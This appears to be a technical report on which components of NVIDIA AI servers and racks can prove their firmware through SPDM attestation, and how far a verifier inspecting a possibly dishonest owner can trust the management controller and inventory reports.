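# Unattested components in AI server platforms: management controllers, switches, retimers and programmable logic

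## The parts of an AI server and how a part proves what it is

An AI server is a computer that does most of its work on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run large AI models. It also contains dozens of smaller parts, many of which run firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads before anything else. Some parts can attest, which means that on request they send a fresh, signed statement of their identity and firmware that someone outside the machine can check. Other parts are unattested components, which hold no signing key or run firmware that nothing measures, so an outsider has to trust them without evidence or rely on what a neighbouring part reports about them.

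A hospital that rents a server to process patient records wants to know that nobody has tampered with it, and attestation was developed for needs like this. Proposals to govern AI chips would use attestation for a harder task. A company or state would agree to limit how many chips it connects or what it runs, and an outside party would use evidence the hardware produces to confirm that it complies. The reliability of that confirmation depends on which parts the evidence covers.

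### Inside an eight-GPU server

For several years the standard unit of an AI data centre has been a server with eight GPUs on one large circuit board. A second board, the motherboard, usually carries two central processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, prepare data and assign work to the GPUs.

Training splits one model across many GPUs, which must constantly exchange results, so NVIDIA connects them with a dedicated link called NVLink. NVLink switch chips on the GPU board connect each GPU to the other seven. Most other traffic in the server uses PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose link of server hardware. PCIe switches share one CPU connection among several devices, and their configuration determines which devices can reach each other. Signals at these speeds weaken over a short stretch of circuit board or cable. A retimer partway along the link receives the weakened signal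 and sends out a clean copy, so every bit on that link passes through it. Network adapters, often one per GPU, carry data between servers so that the eight GPUs can join a cluster of tens of thousands.

A separate set of parts keeps the machine running. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer with its own processor, operating system and network port, and it works even when the main CPUs are off. An administrator can use it remotely to switch the server on, read temperatures and load new firmware into other parts. GPU boards often have their own BMC, which manages the GPUs and sends readings to the host BMC on the motherboard side.

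Below both controllers is the complex programmable logic device (CPLD), a small reprogrammable chip that turns on the supply voltages in the right order, holds other chips in reset until the power is stable and routes slow signals between them. The field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a similar but larger chip. The manufacturer loads a file that defines its circuits, and board designers use it to connect other parts, such as a management controller to many sensors. Even the power supplies, which convert mains current into the direct current that the boards run on, commonly contain a microcontroller that reports how much power the server draws. An inspector might want to trust that figure as a measure of how heavily the server had been used.

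### A rack as one machine

Newer systems spread the same kinds of part over a whole rack. In NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72, the GPUs sit in compute trays and the NVLink switches sit in separate switch trays. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a configuration list for the GB300, shows that each compute tray has two Grace CPUs, four Blackwell Ultra GPUs, four ConnectX-8 network adapters and one BlueField-3, a network adapter with its own processor cores. Each rack has 18 compute trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 90 network adapters.

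The GB200 rack has eighteen compute trays and nine switch trays, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*. Each GPU can move up to 1,800 gigabytes a second over NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* describes a copper spine at the back of the rack that connects the compute trays to the switch trays. This traffic stays on one circuit board in the eight-GPU box, but in the rack it runs between trays, where a technician can reach it.

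The number of management controllers grows too. NVIDIA's documentation for the DGX GB200 describes two in each compute tray, a BMC and a host management controller (HMC), which is the counterpart of the controller on the GPU board. Each takes its own firmware and is listed separately in the release notes (NVIDIA, 2026). A switch tray has a main CPU, which runs the NVOS operating system, and its own BMC. According to NVIDIA's manual for that BMC, some cloud providers require management to be kept separate from control.

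Each rack also has eight power shelves, according to NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*. HPE puts six 5.5-kilowatt supplies and a management controller in each shelf, and Lenovo's *management options* shows that this controller accepts firmware updates. A single rack therefore has 53 management controllers, not counting those inside the network devices: two in each of eighteen compute trays, one in each of nine switch trays and one in each of eight power shelves.

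### Who vouches for what

Attestation needs more than a chip that can sign. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles in attestation, and much of the hardware industry has adopted its terms. The attester is the part that produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against expected values and passes its result to a relying party, which acts on it, for instance by releasing a secret or refusing the machine access to a network.

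The verifier cannot do this alone, because it needs a correct value to compare each hash with. A reference-value provider publishes the values that approved firmware should give. An endorser vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, typically with a certificate for a key inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives NVIDIA both of these roles for its network products. This is hard to avoid, since the manufacturer builds the firmware. Anyone who accepts an adapter's evidence is therefore trusting the manufacturer about both the key and the firmware.

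Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two environments within an attester, one that measures and one that is measured. The separation matters because code that could influence its own measurement could report anything. In a layered start-up, fixed boot code measures the bootloader before running it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and so on. The bottom layer always contains something for which no evidence exists, so the verifier has to rely on the endorser's word for it. This is the root of trust, the small piece of hardware that holds the identity key and takes or signs the measurements.

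A server contains many attesters, which makes it a composite device. The standard example is a large router with several slots, only one of which can reach the verifier. This main slot, the lead attester, collects the other slots' evidence and forwards it to the verifier. It also produces the evidence about the device's layout, meaning how many components there are and how they connect. In a server, a BMC or a dedicated security chip could be the lead attester. Each component's signature protects its own evidence as it passes through the lead attester, but these signatures don't protect the layout evidence, because the lead attester produces it.

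### One SPDM exchange, step by step

Components attest to one another, and through one another to outside verifiers, mostly using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The *SPDM Specification* (2025), published by the industry standards body DMTF, is now at version 1.4.0, and in March 2026 DMTF (2026) announced that ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1 as an international standard. SPDM messages can travel over different kinds of connection, such as slow management buses, where they are carried inside the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), or a mailbox that PCIe devices offer, which is one of the routes in the Linux kernel patches that Wunner posted in 2023. The side that opens the connection is the requester, and the other is the responder. For example, a BMC could be the requester and a GPU the responder, while a verifier in another building waits for the result.

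The BMC first sends three requests: GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS. The GPU replies with the protocol versions it supports, its optional features and the hash and signature algorithms for the rest of the exchange. No signature protects these messages yet, so they prove nothing about the GPU. An interposer, a device on the link that can read, change, delay or drop messages, could remove the stronger algorithms from the list, and neither the BMC nor the GPU would detect the change at this point.

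The BMC next obtains the GPU's certificate chain. It can request short digests to check whether it already holds the chain, and otherwise fetches it with GET_CERTIFICATE. The chain runs from a certificate authority's root certificate, usually through intermediate certificates, to one that covers the GPU's public key. The verifier checks each signature in turn to establish that the authority endorsed this key. This does not prove that the GPU is present, because certificates are not secret and anything that has read one can send a copy. The specification leaves key generation to the manufacturer but strongly recommends a unique key for every device.

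The CHALLENGE request closes that gap. It carries a nonce, a random number of 32 bytes that the BMC has not used before. The GPU adds a random number of its own and signs the transcript of the conversation so far:

signature = Sign(private key, M)

M = negotiation messages ‖ digest and certificate messages ‖ challenge and reply (without the signature)

The double bar means that the messages are joined end to end. The BMC assembles its own copy of M and checks the signature against it with the public key from the certificate. If an interposer altered any earlier message, including the list of algorithms, the two copies differ and the check fails. The nonce rules out a recording of a previous answer. A valid reply therefore proves that the private key was used during this exchange, but it doesn't prove where the GPU is. A genuine GPU in a different rack, connected through a relay, would produce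 an equally valid signature.

Once the GPU's identity is established, the BMC sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with a new nonce. The GPU returns a series of measurement blocks, each a hash or raw value for one item, such as the unchangeable boot code, the updatable firmware, the firmware's settings, or hardware options set by the wiring of certain pins. The verifier compares them with the reference values. A signature over the blocks ties them to the identity from the earlier steps and proves that the holder of the key reported these values, but whether the values are true depends on the code that measured them.

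The specification lets manufacturers choose what to measure under indices 1 to 239, so a device can leave part of its firmware out of the report and still comply. The signature is also optional. Some devices cannot take new measurements while running. A capability flag identifies these devices, and a requester that needs fresh values has to reset them first. On such a device, the nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed hash may date from the last restart.

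Finally, the two sides may agree on session keys with KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH, after which they can encrypt and authenticate their messages. A session proves that later messages come from the endpoint that authenticated itself at the start. Without one, the evidence describes the device only at one moment, and SPDM does not prove where later traffic comes from. Many devices do not use sessions. For example, the commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its network devices include the challenge and the measurements but no key exchange.

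Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) reports that the certificate-based start-up took around 66 milliseconds on an emulated device. The slowest message for the requester was the one used to fetch and check the certificates, at 17.4 milliseconds. Both ends ran on a desktop processor, and a small management chip could take much longer, but a server that needs minutes to start can absorb the delay.

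A bigger limit is that DMTF makes only part of SPDM compulsory. A responder has to handle the opening negotiation and report errors, but certificates, the challenge, measurements and session keys are all optional. A part can therefore comply with SPDM without attesting anything, so "supports SPDM" on a data sheet is little evidence that the part can prove what it is.

### Where the root of trust sits

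SPDM defines the messages but not the root of trust behind them. NVIDIA distinguishes a hardware root of trust inside the device from one outside it, and how much an attacker has to break depends on which kind the device uses.

An internal root of trust is on the same chip as the component it measures. Boot code in read-only memory hashes the firmware as it loads into the processor that will run it, and the identity key stays on the chip. To make the chip misreport the firmware it is running, an attacker has to compromise the silicon or find a flaw in the boot code.

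An external root of trust is a separate chip on the board. It typically reads the flash memory that holds a component's firmware, checks the contents and only then lets the component start. This helps older or simpler parts that have no key of their own, and one chip can guard several of them. But its evidence covers only the memory it read, which connects to the component through the circuit board. Someone who can alter the board may be able to feed the component firmware that differs from the copy that passed the check.

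The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip long fitted in servers and included in the GB300 compute tray, depends even more on other components. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM collects no claims itself, so another component has to feed it the values. If that component supplies false values, the TPM will still sign them.

Many roots of trust build their keys by a scheme of the Trusted Computing Group, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, the design document of an open firmware project for platform security chips, sets out its terms. During manufacture each chip receives a unique device secret (UDS), which sits in one-time-programmable fuses. At start-up the chip combines the UDS with a hash of the first piece of changeable firmware to get a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI), and each layer does the same for the next:

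CDI₁ = F(UDS, H(firmware₁))

CDI₂ = F(CDI₁, H(firmware₂))

Here H is a hash and F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Each layer uses its secret to derive a signing key, called the alias key, and the layer below issues a certificate for that key. If someone changes one layer of firmware, that layer's secret changes, and so does every secret above it. The altered firmware may still sign, but not with the approved version's key.

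Caliptra is an open design for an internal root of trust, launched in 2022 by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It consists of the circuit description, boot code and firmware for a small security block that a chipmaker can build into a CPU, GPU or network adapter. The block measures the host chip's firmware and uses DICE to derive its keys. Because the design is public, outsiders can check it for flaws. However, they cannot tell from the design whether a particular chip contains a faithful copy, so the manufacturer's endorsement is still needed.

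### When the owner is the adversary

In ordinary cloud security, the owner wants the truth about the machine. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes start-up firmware that authenticates every PCIe and USB device and bars those that fail. The attacker it considers is an employee, an impostor or someone in the supply chain, and the firmware is on the defender's side. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may well trust devices on its own premises and distrust those that others own. In a governed system, all the devices are on someone else's premises. The owner controls the building, the administrator passwords and every cable, can open the case between inspections, and may profit from a false report. In the GB300 tray described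 in Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, the BMC is even on its own card. Attestation against an owner has some precedent, since one use case in the RATS architecture is a manufacturer that hides a machine-learning model from attackers who are "potentially the customer themselves". However, that manufacturer has only one secret to protect and can keep it inside one protected environment, while a governance verifier needs a true account of the whole machine. Both tasks rest on the assumption, explicit in OpenPRoT, that nobody can extract the secrets in the fuses. De Freitas and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker never gets the private key, because authentication would otherwise be pointless. This seems safe enough against a thief who has only an afternoon, but an owner may have a laboratory, several years and thousands of chips to destroy in the attempt. An owner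 who finds the keys too well protected can also tamper with the parts that have none.

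## What counts as attested, and which parts of current servers qualify

Manufacturers publish enough about their servers for an outsider to work out roughly which parts can attest. The difficulty is the vocabulary. A data sheet may call a part secure because it checks the signature on its firmware, and a management page may show a version number with "OK" next to it, yet neither lets anyone outside the machine confirm what the part is running. It helps to keep five conditions apart:

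1. The machine's inventory lists the part.
2. The part reports a firmware version.
3. The part loads only firmware that carries its manufacturer's signature.
4. Something measures the part, which means that it hashes the firmware and records the result.
5. The part, or a root of trust that guards it, gives an outsider signed and fresh evidence of what it runs.

Only the fifth is attestation. The other four help an administrator maintain a machine they trust, but they do little for a verifier who distrusts the owner, because their results reach the verifier through software that the owner controls.

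### From inventory to evidence

A server's inventory normally comes from its BMC over Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware. The inventory can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA's manual for the switch-tray BMC includes a sample inventory that gives a count of eleven but lists only nine entries. The two missing entries are probably the NVLink switch chips, which the manual elsewhere treats as firmware components. The sample also has only one CPLD entry, whereas NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists three CPLD firmware images for a switch tray whose BMC runs the same line of software.

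An inventory often shows a health status for each part, and that status can be wrong too. In the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server with Blackwell Ultra chips, the inventory could keep showing a ConnectX-8 network adapter as healthy after the adapter had gone into recovery mode. NVIDIA has since corrected the fault, which involved no deception but would have misled a verifier who relied on the inventory.

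A version number is unsigned text, so altered firmware can report the number of the approved release. Administrators use these numbers to plan updates, and NVIDIA's update tool compares them with the versions in a downloaded package. The results need some interpretation even when everything works. In the sample output for the DGX B300 in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*, all eight GPUs run the same version, but the tool marks one as not up to date because it has no package version to compare with that GPU's version.

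Signature checks do more, since a part that makes them will reject firmware that its owner wrote. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, can make this check twice. According to a respondent in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an external root of trust first authenticates the firmware of the GPU's security processor, and boot code on the GPU then authenticates it again. This protects the GPU, but the result stays inside the machine. An outsider can see only that the part has started, which a part without the check would also do.

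A valid signature also doesn't show that firmware is the approved version, because the manufacturer signed earlier releases too, including any with flaws it has since repaired. The basic update command in the switch-tray manual doesn't check versions, so it will send an older release to the tray, although NVIDIA tells administrators to use the command only for the CPU's start-up firmware and only as a last resort. Some devices limit such downgrades by storing a minimum security version. Under the latest definition in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, the adapter's evidence includes this minimum and the status of debug tokens, which are permissions for customer support or for debug firmware. The evidence also shows whether anyone has applied a token since the last reset. A verifier needs this information because firmware with a genuine signature may not be the ordinary production release.

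Measurement comes closest to attestation, but the two can differ, as in the GB200 switch tray. As the tray's CPU starts, the firmware records a hash of each start-up stage in the registers of a TPM. According to *TPM Measurements*, in version 4.0 of NVIDIA's attestation guide, remote attestation supports only registers 0 and 7, which cover the core start-up firmware, its drivers and its security settings. Anything the tray hashes into another register counts as measured, but not as attested until the TPM signs that register's value for a verifier who has a reference value to compare it with.

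Freshness depends on who chooses the nonce. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes two ways to get the same evidence from the switch tray. Over Redfish, the requester supplies the nonce. Over NVUE, the management interface of the switch's operating system, the nonce is optional, and the BMC generates one if the caller leaves it out. The signature is valid either way, but if the verifier didn't choose the nonce, an owner could collect good measurements, load different firmware and later hand over the old evidence. For BlueField adapters, NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* makes the client responsible for generating a new nonce each time, although the first sample request on the page contains none.

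The requirement that evidence reach an outsider is also hard to meet, because the verifier receives evidence only while the owner cooperates. Both routes into the switch tray require a login issued by the owner. The verifier deals only with a central collector, such as the BMC, and cannot see how it gathers measurements from the other parts. On BlueField, the adapter's BMC also logs every new request, so an owner who reads the log knows when someone has checked. None of this lets the owner forge a signature.

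### What silence means

A verifier that requests evidence about a retimer and gets no response cannot distinguish between three possible causes. The retimer may be unable to attest, the server's manufacturer or owner may have disabled attestation, or the owner may have configured the BMC to drop the request, which amounts to a refusal.

SPDM's opening negotiation does not reliably show whether a device can attest, because no signature protects it at first. An interposer that removes the signing features from a device's reply may also prevent the later signature that would have exposed the change. The requester then records the device as unable to attest, as it would for a device that really lacks the ability. If the requester sends a challenge anyway, the interposer can drop it.

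Attestation can also be switched off without interference on the link. In NVIDIA's guide, the sample record for the switch tray's BMC root has a field that shows whether component integrity is enabled. It is enabled in the sample, but the field's existence suggests that it can be disabled. The BMC fills in this field, so a verifier who reads "disabled" is relying solely on the BMC's report.

Ordinary faults can also keep a component from being reported. On the DGX B300, a brief timeout while the management controller was looking for devices could stop it from creating an entry for one of them. That device's firmware version, temperature and power readings were then unavailable through Redfish until NVIDIA changed the software to retry. Sometimes the software release is the reason. According to the switch-tray manual, release 88.0002.0472 did not include the CPLD or either of the two NVLink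 switches on one system model.

A failed check can be as ambiguous as a missing one, because a GPU can fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, and they then work normally. However, the repair changes the hardware measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers before release r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values as legitimate, so the GPU fails attestation.

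Something similar could happen with firmware copies. In the switch tray, each component with an external root of trust has two flash memories for its firmware. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, both have the same reference value because their contents are identical in a stable state. A sample record in the switch-tray manual shows a root of trust with automatic copying turned off and the copy still pending. If the two memories held different firmware releases at that point, a strict comparison would presumably fail.

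A verifier can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance which parts must respond. That list has to come from the manufacturer or an inspection, because a list from the machine could leave out whatever the owner wants to hide. If a server model has five attesters and only four respond, the verifier fails the machine without first finding out why. The owner then has to repair the part, replace it or let an inspector in.

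This rule will produce false alarms, which add up in a large cluster. At 72 GPUs per rack, ten thousand GPUs fill 139 racks. With nine switch trays per rack and five SPDM attesters per tray, the switch trays alone contain 6,255 attesters. If one in a thousand failed to respond for benign reasons, the verifier would have about six cases to investigate in every round. That seems manageable, particularly if most of those attesters respond on a second attempt.

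The rule does not help with parts that were never expected to provide evidence. If no reference list includes evidence from a CPLD as a requirement, a verifier learns nothing from its absence, and a dishonest owner who modifies the CPLD loses nothing by withholding it.

### The GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA documents attestation in unusual detail for the GB200 switch tray, which connects the rack's GPUs to one another. NVIDIA lists five parts of the tray that respond to SPDM requests: the BMC, the CPU's start-up firmware, the FPGA and the two NVLink switch chips. An external root of trust protects each part. It hashes both flash memories and two regions of its own internal flash, then signs the results with a key that never leaves it. The tray's CPU also has a TPM, which signs measurements of the bootloaders and some start-up settings.

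The TPM's evidence ends at the bootloaders of NVOS, the switch's operating system. The BMC does not provide this evidence, so an administrator can obtain it only through NVOS, over a separate management network. A verifier who wants evidence from both the five SPDM attesters and the TPM therefore needs access to NVOS, or to both NVOS and the BMC.

NVIDIA publishes the expected values in signed files that match its firmware packages. The tray has three packages, so it has three sets of these values. The BMC package always includes an FPGA image, and the verifier has to check the BMC and the FPGA against the same package. The two switch chips share one set of values because they should always run the same firmware, except for a short time during an update.

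The reference files leave out serial numbers and other measurements that differ between units, since no general file could contain every serial number. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. This is sensible for a customer who wants to know whether the firmware is genuine. A governance verifier would also want to know which unit produced the measurements, so it would have to keep its own records of the ignored values.

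The tray's CPLD is not on the list of attesters. It appears in the BMC's inventory, but the manual notes that it is the only component there without a meaningful version. As far as these documents show, it meets only the first of the five conditions. It may accept only signed firmware, but the documents do not establish this, and a signature check would not count as attestation.

The FPGA and the CPLD both contain programmable logic and are in the same tray, but NVIDIA gave the FPGA an external root of trust and apparently left the CPLD without one. NVIDIA therefore already had a way to measure a file that defines a chip's circuits. It may have left the CPLD out because of cost, or because it thought a small chip for power and resets needed less protection. The later section on programmable logic covers what an altered CPLD could do.

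The GB300 compute tray seems to have a similar gap. The firmware list in *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* includes separate roots of trust for the BMC and the host management controller. It gives a version number for the host management controller's CPLD but lists no root of trust for it. Unlike its counterpart in the switch tray, this CPLD reports a version, but that does not help a verifier.

### Two eight-GPU servers, part by part

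NVIDIA has published sample output from the tool that lists installed firmware on the DGX H100 and the DGX B300. The two samples are on separate pages, both titled *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*. External roots of trust have their own entries in these lists. For example, the entry for a GPU's external root is next to the entry for the GPU, so readers can match the roots of trust to the components they protect.

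The counts below exclude the entries for the roots themselves, which would inflate the number of protected parts. They also exclude the InfoROM entries, because an InfoROM is a small store of configuration data belonging to a GPU or NVLink switch, not a separate component. This leaves 37 entries for the H100 and 55 for the B300.

| Part | DGX H100 | DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | 2 with external root | 2 with external root |
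| CPU start-up firmware | 1 with external root | 1 with external root |
| FPGA | 1 with external root | 1 with external root |
| NVLink switches | 4 with external root | 2 with external root |
| NVLink management adapter | none listed | 1 with external root |
| GPUs | 8 with external root | 8 without external root; internal root likely |
| Other NVIDIA network adapters | none listed | 10 with internal root |
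| PCIe switches | 1 with external root, 2 without | 2 without |
| Retimers | 10 without | none listed |
| CPLDs | 2 without | 4 without |
| Power supplies | 6 without | 12 without |
| "SMA" entries | none listed | 12 without |
| **Total** | **37: 17 with external root, 20 without** | **55: 7 with external root, 18 GPUs and adapters, 30 with no sign of either root** |

In the H100 server, 54 per cent of entries show no root of trust, compared with 55 per cent in the B300. Without power supplies, the figures fall to 14 of 31 entries (45 per cent) in the H100 and 18 of 43 (42 per cent) in the B300. These percentages do not measure how much harm each part could do, since a power supply and a GPU each count as one entry.

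A verifier cannot inspect the parts in the 20 H100 entries once and rely on the result indefinitely, because their firmware can change. The package names in the sample suggest that it dates from late 2023. NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1* lists newer firmware for all four kinds of part without an external root: the retimers on the GPU board, which went from version 1.31.7 to 2.7.20, both CPLDs, both unguarded PCIe switches and the power supplies.

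Protection can be uneven within one machine. Of the three PCIe switches in the H100, the one on the GPU board has an external root of trust, and the two Broadcom switches on the motherboard side do not. An external root of trust can therefore protect a PCIe switch, and NVIDIA added one where it presumably thought the protection was worthwhile. None of the ten retimers has one, including the eight on the same GPU board as the protected switch.

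The twelve "SMA" entries on the B300 are harder to interpret. Eight are labeled SXM, NVIDIA's name for its GPU modules, and four are labeled ConnectX. These counts would fit small controllers that help manage the GPU modules and network adapters, but that is a guess. Each entry has a version number, but none has a matching root of trust. A verifier could reasonably ask NVIDIA what these components do before deciding whether to ignore them.

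The B300 list has no retimers. The server may not need any, perhaps because its layout keeps the links short, or it may contain retimers that report nothing to this tool. The list alone is not enough to tell which is true.

Both lists also leave out some parts of their machines. *Version 25.10.1* gives firmware versions for several models of solid-state drive, two kinds of Intel network adapter and a TPM, none of which appear in the H100 sample. The number of parts that run firmware is therefore higher than 37. The TPM can sign evidence, but the drives and the Intel adapters would need the same examination as everything else.

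A root of trust on the list shows that the hardware could produce evidence, but doesn't prove that the fifth condition holds. The forum thread on Hopper describes the external root as an SPDM responder that can attest to itself and to the contents of the flash. To count as attestation, the evidence must also reach a verifier who has reference values for that part. The GB200 documents show this full route for the switch tray. For the eight-GPU servers, it is safer to read 17 and 7 as counts of parts with an external root than as counts of parts that an outsider can check today.

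### Roots inside the chip

The biggest change between the two servers is that all eight GPUs in the H100 server have external roots of trust, while none in the B300 server does. The B300 GPUs are probably no less protected, because a GPU can have a root of trust on its own chip, which a firmware inventory would not list separately.

Hopper had both kinds. According to the forum thread, the external root makes the first of the two firmware checks because it controls the board's flash memory and updates to it. The GPU signs its own SPDM messages. If NVIDIA removed the external root from such a design, the GPU could still attest for itself, but the board would lose a second, independent check on the flash.

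The B300's GPUs probably have an internal root, but this is an inference. NVIDIA is unlikely to have removed the signing key from its most valuable chip, and it has an established system for checking GPU evidence. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows sample entries from NVIDIA's reference-value service for Hopper GPU drivers and firmware, network adapters and NVLink switches. But a verifier should confirm the internal root in the particular GPU's documentation, because Hopper's design and NVIDIA's incentives don't prove that it is there.

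The network adapters have a stronger claim to count as attested. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes an adapter that has its own hardware root of trust and builds part of its certificate chain each time it starts. The first three certificates come with the device image. NVIDIA adds the fourth during manufacture and stores it in write-protected memory. At start-up, the root of trust and privileged code generate two more. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The adapter signs the measurements with the private key for the last certificate.

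So a verifier gets the firmware hashes in two places, the certificates and the signed measurements, and can check that they agree. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* describes a similar arrangement for the previous adapter, with one more certificate in the chain. BlueField-3 uses two roots, an internal one that covers the processor cores and network functions and an external one that covers the adapter's own management controller.

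The B300 inventory has eight entries labelled "ConnectX" and two labelled "CX7NIC", which suggests ConnectX-7. The two CX7NIC cards are probably BlueField-3 adapters with a misleading label. Their firmware version begins with 32, as does the BlueField-3 version in release notes from NVIDIA (2026), while the ConnectX-7 release in the reference-value service begins with 28. The mistake doesn't change the count, since NVIDIA lists both products as supporting SPDM, but it shows that inventory labels are weak evidence of what a component is, even when nobody is trying to deceive.

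With the ten adapters confirmed, 17 of the B300's 55 entries have a documented root of trust of either kind. If the GPUs also have internal roots, the number rises to 25. The inventory gives no reason to expect attestation evidence from the remaining 30, but some of them could still have an internal root that NVIDIA's documents do not mention.

For parts that do attest, coverage varies with the firmware release. In the ConnectX-8 measurement definition, the field that now shows debug-token status was reserved in version 1.1.0 and took on its current meaning in version 1.2.0. Version 1.3.0 added the minimum security versions. An adapter that uses version 1.1.0 can therefore pass every signature check without revealing whether someone has enabled debug firmware. To detect this, a verifier must require version 1.2.0 or later of the definition as well as a valid signature.

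NVIDIA appears to be moving more roots of trust onto the chips themselves. Version 6.0 of NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip among the parts that support SPDM, along with three generations of ConnectX, BlueField-3 and the external roots of trust. The switch chip's evidence includes hashes of two sets of firmware, their configuration and the hardware configuration, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*. In the GB200 tray, by contrast, a separate chip had to supply the evidence about the switch's firmware.

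NVIDIA has also published certificates for the identity of the switch tray in its Vera Rubin racks, according to its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*. A certified tray identity could let a verifier check a larger unit than a single chip. Its value will depend on where the key is stored and whether the owner can move the key to another tray. A tray identity also does not show that every CPLD or retimer in the tray has its own key.

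### Other manufacturers' chips and cloud companies' own designs

NVIDIA's release notes identify the H100's unguarded PCIe switches as Broadcom's PEX89072, from the PEX89000 family, and its retimers as Astera Labs' PT5161L, from the Aries family. The inventory shows that NVIDIA did not put an external root of trust beside these chips, but it does not show whether either chip has an internal root and an SPDM responder.

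Even if a retimer supported attestation, it would remain unattested in the finished server unless several other conditions were met. The server would have to give the verifier a route to the chip, Broadcom or Astera would have to certify the keys and publish reference values, and the server manufacturer would have to leave the feature on. A governance scheme that includes evidence from retimers therefore requires negotiating with at least two companies for each server model, the chip maker and the server manufacturer.

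The counts for the two DGX servers do not carry over to AMD's Instinct platforms either, because those use different GPUs and a different link between GPUs, and the server builder chooses many of the surrounding parts. The same five conditions apply, but a fair comparison would need a parts list for a specific Instinct server, with the attesters marked. A general statement that an accelerator supports attestation would cover only the accelerator's entry in that list.

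Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each developed security hardware for their own servers, called Titan, Cerberus and Nitro respectively. With these designs, who is independent of the company matters more than how many attesters there are. A cloud company that designs the root of trust, issues its certificates and publishes the reference values can learn a great deal about its own machines and reassure customers who already trust it. In a governed system, though, that company may be the owner under inspection. If it also controls the certificates, it can certify any key it likes, and a valid signature would prove only that the company vouches for its own claims. An independent body would have to control the certificates, or audit how the company makes the chips and assigns their keys.

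NVIDIA's external roots avoid this problem when somebody else owns the server. They accept only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026). This helps a governance verifier because the owner cannot substitute its own authority, though an ordinary customer might find it restrictive. ConnectX-8 keeps NVIDIA's certificate chain in slot 0 but lets customers install their own chains in the other slots. A verifier should therefore ask for slot 0 and check that the chain ends at NVIDIA's root, since a valid chain from any other slot may lead back to the owner.

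## Whether the management controller can be trusted to report on the machine

A part that signs its own evidence still needs something to carry that evidence out of the machine. In most servers the BMC does this, by requesting the evidence and passing it to the verifier. The BMC also reports which parts the machine contains, their serial numbers and temperatures, and whether the power is on. Signatures protect the evidence it collects from other parts, but nothing comparable protects its own reports, so a verifier who uses them has to trust the BMC and whoever controls it.

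### Collector and witness in one exchange

Both jobs appear in the attestation of the GB200 switch tray, where the outside verifier communicates only with the BMC. The BMC gives the verifier a list of the tray's five external roots of trust and, on request, the measurements from each one. In NVIDIA's sample output, only one field of the result holds signed data, and the BMC supplies the others. The BMC also writes the list and a record for each root of trust, which includes a link to the component it protects.

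Suppose the verifier asks about the first of the tray's two NVLink switches. The signed hashes show that a genuine root of trust measured approved switch firmware. But both switches run the same firmware, so the hashes don't show which switch they came from, and the verifier has to rely on the BMC's label.

*Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023), a design document for OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware used by several large manufacturers, explains where such a list comes from. A background program discovers devices, matches each one to a configuration file, fetches the certificates and then waits for requests. Devices on an MCTP connection announce whether they support SPDM. The program cannot detect support in the same way on PCIe devices, so someone has to give it the model numbers to look for. There is also no universal way to match a PCIe device's address to its inventory entry,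 and Sun leaves that to the manufacturer. A PCIe device missing from the configuration may therefore never receive a request, and the position the BMC reports for a device depends on a mapping someone wrote by hand.

The BMC can also check evidence itself. In its management requirements for servers built on its processors, Arm (2024) recommends that the BMC request attestation or measurements at least once while the machine is running and again after every firmware update or reset. The BMC can then stop communicating with any device whose firmware is unknown, altered or out of date. This is useful to an owner maintaining thousands of machines. For an outside verifier, though, the BMC's report that all devices passed is another unsigned statement, so the verifier should ask for the signed evidence and check it itself.

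### Why a relay might not need trust

There is a good argument that the verifier doesn't need to trust the collector. Each part signs its evidence with a private key that stays inside its root of trust, and Sun's design gives the BMC the certificates but never the private keys. If the BMC changes a hash, the signature fails, and if it replays an old response, the nonce doesn't match the one the verifier chose. Even a BMC under an attacker's full control cannot turn evidence of altered GPU firmware into evidence of the approved version.

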